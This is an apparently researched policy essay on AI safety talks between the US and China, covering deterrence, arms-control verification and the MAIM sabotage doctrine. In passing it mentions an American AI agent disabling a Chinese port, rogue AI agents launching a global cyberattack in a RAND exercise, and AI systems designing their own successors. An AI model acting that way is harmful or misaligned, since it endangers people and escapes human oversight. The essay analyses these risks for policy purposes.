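The speaker will find the questions after her talk harder to handle than the talk itself. If the defence university professor asks whether her method works on small models, she can point to the results in the paper. If he asks how to adapt it to software that picks targets for a drone, she should decline and explain why, so that he doesn't think she is being rude. Over dinner she may be tempted to talk about methods that failed, so her employer should decide in advance which of them she must not discuss.

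She should also turn down a fee or a follow-up contract from either PLA academic. Help can be illegal with or without payment, but a contract makes it very easy to prove who the help was for.

Attending on these terms seems worthwhile, because she shares only what anyone could download and may learn which failures worry PLA researchers. The main problem is the man from the intelligence bureau. He would learn little from a public lecture, but his presence makes any casual conversation a legal risk, so a sensible company would ask the organisers to leave him out.

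### Chinese developers and the PLA

The PLA academics at that workshop would have as much reason to wonder whom the American researcher works for, since several American developers serve the Pentagon. The public evidence of military ties on the Chinese side varies a lot in quality.

In June 2025 a senior American official told Reuters that DeepSeek was supporting China's military and intelligence operations, and that its name appeared more than 150 times in procurement records of the PLA and related organisations. Reuters couldn't verify the records. Even if the count is right, it alone doesn't show that DeepSeek worked with the PLA, because a military buyer can install the company's published weights without asking it. The same applies to an autonomous military vehicle that the state arms maker Norinco showed in 2025 and said ran on DeepSeek. PLA-linked researchers had earlier adapted the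 published weights of Meta's Llama without asking Meta.

BIS put Zhipu, now Z.ai, on the Entity List in January 2025, saying its research advanced China's military modernisation. The Pentagon added Tencent to its own list of Chinese military companies the same month. Both companies rejected the accusations. The lists show what American officials believe, but the government publishes little of the evidence behind them.

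Contracts are better evidence. Researchers at CSET examined nearly 3,000 AI-related contract awards that the PLA published for 2023 and 2024, and found that the winners included many private companies and universities as well as the traditional state arms makers. This establishes that the PLA buys widely from civilian suppliers, but not that every leading model developer works for it.

Chinese developers have less freedom to discuss such work, whatever its extent. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support intelligence work and to keep what they know of it secret. An engineer couldn't safely admit to having helped the PLA, or prove that a denial was true. In early 2025 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States, partly for fear that they would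 reveal secrets.

American law can also compel a company to help an intelligence agency and keep that help secret. The clearest difference is in a company's ability to object. Anthropic sued the Pentagon and won one of its two cases, while no Chinese developer is known to have challenged the PLA in court. An American talking to a Chinese engineer should therefore assume that the PLA can obtain anything the American says, even if the engineer is sincere and would rather keep it private.

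Chinese developers may still have useful things to say. They publish a great deal about their models, and Zhipu signed the same voluntary safety commitments as the large American developers at a summit in Seoul in 2024. Questions about published models are the easiest for them to answer, while a question about a military customer probably endangers the person asked.

### Should developers be in the room?

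The strongest reason to include developers in talks between governments is that they know things officials don't. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* points out that the private sector has studied AI safety far more than the government has. For example, the NSA learned of the cryptography findings from the companies, even though it employs many mathematicians. If an American AI agent disables a Chinese port, its developer's engineers will be the only people who can quickly explain what it was doing.

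The government depends less on developers for testing. CAISI has run dozens of evaluations, and VandeHei considers the NSA capable of attacking top models to find their weak points. Officials could therefore discuss testing methods without a developer present, but they would have much more trouble discussing why a model failed.

The first objection is that developers want access to customers, weaker competitors and light rules, and arguments for these can look very like safety advice. A company that is behind on open models might sincerely believe they are dangerous. Smaller developers already worry that the June order's unpublished rules will steer customers towards the closed models of the companies that were invited to discuss those rules. Nolan reports that Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy nonprofit, objected that "if only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't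 work".

Companies also have no mandate to decide how much of the American lead to trade for safety, and a promise from Anthropic or OpenAI wouldn't bind the United States. The Logan Act of 1799 forbids private citizens to negotiate with foreign governments over disputes with the United States, although prosecutors have never won a conviction under it.

Trade talks suggest a workable arrangement. The US Trade Representative has committees of industry advisers with security clearances, who can read and comment on confidential negotiating texts but don't negotiate. Greer, who holds that office, already helps lead the talks with China, so he could set up a similar committee for AI safety. It should include small and open-model developers, and some independent testers with nothing to sell, because critics have long complained that the trade committees mostly serve large companies. The committee's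 engineers could join a session with the Chinese on how a particular fault arose, then leave before officials discussed what to offer in return.

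## Does openness about safety weaken deterrence?

Officials who want to tell a rival about AI safety will hear the objection that openness weakens deterrence, and sometimes it does. Much depends on whether they explain how a weapon fails or only how its owner controls it. Staying silent also has drawbacks.

### How openness can weaken deterrence

A state can deter an attack by convincing a rival that the attack would fail (denial) or that the response would hurt too much (punishment). In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Karl Mueller of RAND adds reassurance, which makes peace more attractive to the rival.

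Revealing a fault mainly weakens deterrence by denial. If China learned what disables Taiwan's sea drones, it would have less reason to expect an invasion to fail. Learning what disables an American patrol boat would hardly change China's estimate of how the United States would respond to the sinking of a destroyer.

Revealing a serious enough fault can also weaken deterrence by punishment. In the early 1930s Britain opposed arms inspections partly because its stocks of war material had run dangerously low. It had promised in the Locarno treaty to help defend France against Germany, and ministers feared that inspectors would show France how poorly equipped Britain was to keep that promise. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) quotes the head of the navy, who worried about exposing the "bareness of the cupboard".

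Openness can also end uncertainty that helps a defender. Suppose Taiwan gets the 1,320 ramming boats it wants, and Chinese planners guess that between 20% and 60% of them would reach their targets. A cautious planner has to prepare for 60%, or 792 hits. If he learns that the true figure is 40%, he can prepare for only 528, even though 40% is the middle of his original range. But learning the true figure could deter a reckless planner who had been counting on 20%.

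Imbrie and Kania warn that a rival may use what it learns about safety to make its own AI reliable enough to deploy. This resembles the old worry that safer warheads would lead Pakistan to keep more of them ready.

### How it can strengthen deterrence

Deterrence works only if the rival believes that holding back will keep it safe. If Chinese commanders think American drone boats may open fire by mistake, they have more reason to sink the boats first. Telling them who must approve an attack makes restraint more attractive and reveals little about how to beat the boats.

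A state also needs its warnings to look deliberate. Suppose American drone boats swerve towards Chinese ships ten times a year, twice as a warning and eight times because of a fault. A Chinese captain who knows this will sensibly ignore most swerves. If the boats show red lights during seven of the eight faults, only three unlit swerves remain, and two of them are warnings. The chance that an unlit swerve is deliberate rises from 20% to 67%. But the one unlit fault becomes more dangerous, because the captain will probably take it for a threat.

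Openness may also calm a rival who fears the other side is about to leap ahead. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, argues in the RAND volume that the greatest danger comes before the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most important tasks at least as well as people), while neither side knows what the other has. She thinks a faster and more transparent race might be safer. Miles Brundage, another contributor, thinks the speed is itself the danger, because competition leads companies to cut corners on safety.

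They disagree mainly about speed. A country could accept Brundage's warning and still tell its rival roughly how strong its models are. But this reassures the rival only if the lead is modest, since proof of a huge lead would confirm the rival's worst fear.

### Two thresholds

Coe and Vaynman explain why rivals so rarely agree to limit weapons, even though both would save money. An agreement needs enough monitoring to catch cheating, but monitoring also reveals information that would help the inspecting country win a war. Sometimes any monitoring thorough enough to deter cheating would reveal more than the inspected country can safely allow.

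Leaving out the model's discount for future gains, a country will comply if:

chance of losing the reward × value of the reward ≥ chance that cheating works × gain from it − cost of trying

Suppose two countries agree not to put torpedoes on drone boats. The numbers in this example are invented. A country that runs a secret torpedo programme loses 1 point and has a 20% chance of success, which brings 35 points. The reward for complying is 10 points, which a cheating country loses if the torpedoes appear or if inspectors catch the programme first.

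If inspectors catch half of the attempts that haven't yet succeeded, the cheat loses the reward 60% of the time (20% plus half of the other 80%). Its expected loss of 6 points then equals its expected gain of 0.2 × 35 − 1 = 6 points, so it has no net gain from cheating. The first threshold is therefore 50% detection.

The second threshold depends on what else inspectors see. Suppose the agreement is worth 60 points to the inspecting country, and an attack would be worth 40 without inspections. More access raises the value of attacking, because inspectors also learn where the boats are and how they work.

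| | Boats built at a civilian shipyard | Boats built inside a naval base |
|---|---|---|
| Least detection that deters cheating | 50% | 50% |
| Extra value of an attack for each 10 points of detection | 2.5 points | 5 points |
| Most detection before attacking pays better than complying | 80% | 40% |
| Is there a deal? | Yes, anywhere from 50% to 80% | No |

At the naval base, a 40% detection rate lets the other side cheat, while a 50% rate gives the inspecting country a reason to attack. To solve this, the countries would have to change what inspectors see or find another way to detect torpedoes, since more goodwill at the talks wouldn't help.

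Coe and Vaynman note that between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships but failed to limit aircraft. Battleships take years to build in the open, so spies and newspapers could do the monitoring. Limits on aircraft failed because factories could switch from civilian to military planes.

In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspecting Soviet missile sites at any time, then decided it couldn't accept such visits itself. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles succeeded with narrower access. A sensor at a missile factory showed whether a departing missile was the banned type without revealing the design of permitted missiles.

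Military AI looks more like the aircraft than the battleships because the software is small, changes quickly and often resembles civilian software. In the RAND volume, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, where monitoring would expose military and economic secrets. They propose that leading states and companies agree to make military AI visibly different, for example by using separate hardware. That would help with a patrol boat's computer, but a military's general-purpose model would still run on the same chips as civilian models.

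### Talks that limit no weapons

Most AI safety talks avoid this problem because they don't limit weapons. A navy that promises to keep its boats 500 metres away has little to gain by cheating, and the other side can see whether it does. A government that joins an incident channel doesn't have to prove that it has no hidden weapons, so the first threshold doesn't apply.

The second threshold still matters, but each country can stay below it without the other's agreement. It can explain its chain of command without disclosing anything about its sensors. This makes safety talks a much easier starting point than arms control.

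Promises about safety avoid the arms control problem only until keeping them puts a state at a disadvantage. If two navies promise to test every boat for a year, one that secretly stops after six months gets its boats to sea first. Its rival will then want to see test records, which also reveal how the boats fail. This is the same problem states face in arms control, where the information needed to verify a promise can expose military weaknesses.

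### What silence tells a rival

A state will usually reveal facts that make it look strong, with or without an agreement. Rivals know this, so they may treat silence as a sign of weakness.

Suppose a navy has five types of drone boat, which fail under jamming 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% of the time. A rival knows these rates but not which type has which, so it assumes 30% for each. The navy publishes the two best results to impress the rival. The rival now assumes 40% for the other three, so the navy gains by publishing the 30% result too. The rival then assumes 45% for the last two, so the navy gains by publishing the 40% result as well. The rival can now infer that the remaining type fails 50% of the time, even though the navy never published that result.

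If a navy decides before its tests to keep all the results secret, it can't boast about the good ones, but a rival learns nothing from its silence about any particular test. If an American developer publishes hacking scores for every model and then leaves them out for one, Chinese analysts would notice. China keeps so much secret that others can infer less from its silence about any one system.

Silence can also mislead an adversary. Iraq had suspended its weapons of mass destruction programmes by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspectors at Saddam Hussein's palaces and the offices of those who guarded him. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to overthrow him, so he had good reason to fear inspections. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons. Coe and Vaynman argue that the 2003 war would not have happened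 without this conflict between transparency and security. That may go too far, since Washington had other reasons to want Saddam gone, but the mistake did strengthen the case for war.

A state that can't answer a question should give its reason and, if possible, offer something less revealing. For example, an American officer who won't explain how a boat detects jamming can still say what the boat does after detecting it, if the US Navy has already published that.

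### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Transparency and security conflict most in proposals to deter a rival from building powerful AI at all. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) made the best-known of these proposals, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Dan Hendrycks directs the American nonprofit Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI.

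"Superintelligence Strategy" defines superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A country that controlled it alone might dominate all others, so the paper predicts that rivals will sabotage any project that seems close to building it. If every government expects this, none should try. The paper calls this form of deterrence mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). Sabotage could begin covertly and escalate to open cyberattacks and then strikes on data centres. Unlike nuclear deterrence, which relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack, MAIM relies on the threat of sabotage before a project is finished.

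A government therefore has to see what its rival is building. Jason Ross Arnold, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), doubts that it can. Spies can count chips and data centres, but better algorithms are much harder to spot. In January 2025 DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials, partly because its developers had found cheaper methods. A government could also mistake an ordinary cloud data centre for a threat and attack it.

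In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply that any race to superintelligence would cause these dangers, and that MAIM reduces them through agreed warnings, inspections and talks about where the limits lie. The first point is fair, because a frightened government might attack on poor information even without such a doctrine. But preparing sabotage in advance makes it easier to act on a mistake.

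Arnold's other objection is harder to answer. Monitoring good enough for MAIM might also let a rival steal the methods it finds, which is the naval base problem again. Hendrycks and Khoja give AI systems designing their own successors as an example of a project worth stopping. An inspector who can tell whether AI systems are doing this will probably learn something about how they do it.

Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to give states the leverage to demand inspections. In *Refining MAIM*, David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute calls this circular, because a state can't credibly threaten to punish something it can't detect, yet it needs the threat to gain the access that would make detection possible. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that states can start with espionage and add inspections later. That could work for a very large project, but it doesn't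 address small and well-hidden ones.

Abecassis would draw the line earlier, at chip factories or large concentrations of computing power. These are more like battleships because they are big, expensive and slow to build. But governments would then also have to hold back many harmless uses of AI.

Critics also doubt that sabotage would stop a determined state. Abecassis notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm used against Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. A developer whose training run goes wrong can return to an earlier copy of the model. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage is still useful if it slows a race, raises its cost and shows which states refuse to back down.

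MAIM also fits badly with good security. Developers need to protect their weights from thieves, but *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if projects became very hard to hack or sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain. A safety team's effective security work could also alarm a rival, and Hendrycks and Khoja advise against protections that rivals could see as a drastic escalation.

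MAIM would also make it harder to talk honestly about accidents. James Fearon, another contributor to the RAND volume, observes that a military may not know whether a failure came from an enemy's hacking or its own mistake. If Washington and Beijing were both secretly sabotaging AI projects, a developer would have good reason to hide a failed training run, because the saboteur could learn from a report what had worked. Each government would also have more reason to doubt a report that a failure was accidental.

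Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, prefer to deter attacks by making the AI industry resilient enough to survive them. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurance. Resilience is fairly safe to disclose. The United States could signal to China that sabotage is unlikely to work by announcing that its developers keep backups in several places, without saying where. However, someone has to pay for the backups even if nobody attacks.

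Much of this dispute depends on whether superintelligence would give its owner decisive power. If it would, an American project that nobody can stop could hardly reassure China. Fearon thinks it wouldn't, at least against a nuclear power, because submarines, mobile launchers and decoys would still make a disarming first strike far too risky. He makes a strong case, but Mueller adds that leaders act on what they believe. A government that wrongly expected to lose its nuclear deterrent might still attack.

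### What exercises add

RAND tested how people might react to news of a rival's lead. In *Infinite Potential*, Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) ran one scenario six times with participants who advised an American president. In the first turn, participants received intelligence reports that China had begun a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second, an American company claimed to have reached AGI and asked for government support.

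Participants who believed that the first country to reach AGI would gain an advantage favoured a more aggressive response, which would have required cutting short the government's usual procedures. Those who worried more about AI's dangers to humanity were more willing to give up some advantage to reach an understanding with China. They also wanted the government to be able to judge quickly whether such a lead would last.

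The exercise is useful evidence that beliefs about a rival's lead affect how much risk officials will accept. It doesn't show that openness would correct those beliefs, because it didn't compare versions with more and less disclosure. The participants also played only the American side.

RAND's *Infinite Potential* report on a "Robot Insurgency" describes another exercise in the series, which began with a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. A key need in the exercise was finding out who or what was responsible. An incident channel could help with that, although the exercise didn't test one.

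Abecassis draws on what he admits is a limited sample of tabletop games, in which the American and Chinese players commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects in secret. Both projects slowed down but neither stopped. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* uses game theory and similarly finds that both countries choose sabotage even though cooperation would bring more growth. But the simplest version of its model is a single-round Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player always does better by refusing to cooperate, so the result follows from the choice of game.

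### Is human control separate from the race?

Bessent said the Shenzhen agreement on human involvement had "nothing to do with competition". In the same CNBC interview, he welcomed limits on China's remote access to chips, according to a Reuters report on AsiaOne.

He is right that rivals can make such an agreement while they compete. Trump and Xi reached theirs three days after Washington announced new chip rules. But keeping it depends on what the humans have to decide.

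Competition gives leaders little reason to hand decisions about nuclear launches and large operations to software. No president wants software to start a war without approval, whatever the other side does. Keeping a promise to leave these decisions to humans is in each country's own interest, so neither needs to inspect the other.

Requiring human approval for each attack can make a military lose a fight. Suppose a drone boat can fire two seconds after it detects a target, but an officer needs 20 seconds to approve the shot. If two boats are closing at 31 metres per second, the gap between them would shrink by 62 metres in two seconds and by 620 metres in 20. If one navy stops requiring the officer's approval, the other will feel pressure to do the same.

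Neither navy could easily check whether the other's boats wait for approval, because a boat that waits looks the same as one that doesn't. Inspecting the software would settle the question, but it would also reveal how the boat chooses its targets. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, cheating is tempting, spying is a poor way to catch it, and inspection is dangerous. Bessent's claim therefore holds for the decision to start a major operation, but probably not for the thousands of smaller decisions that follow.
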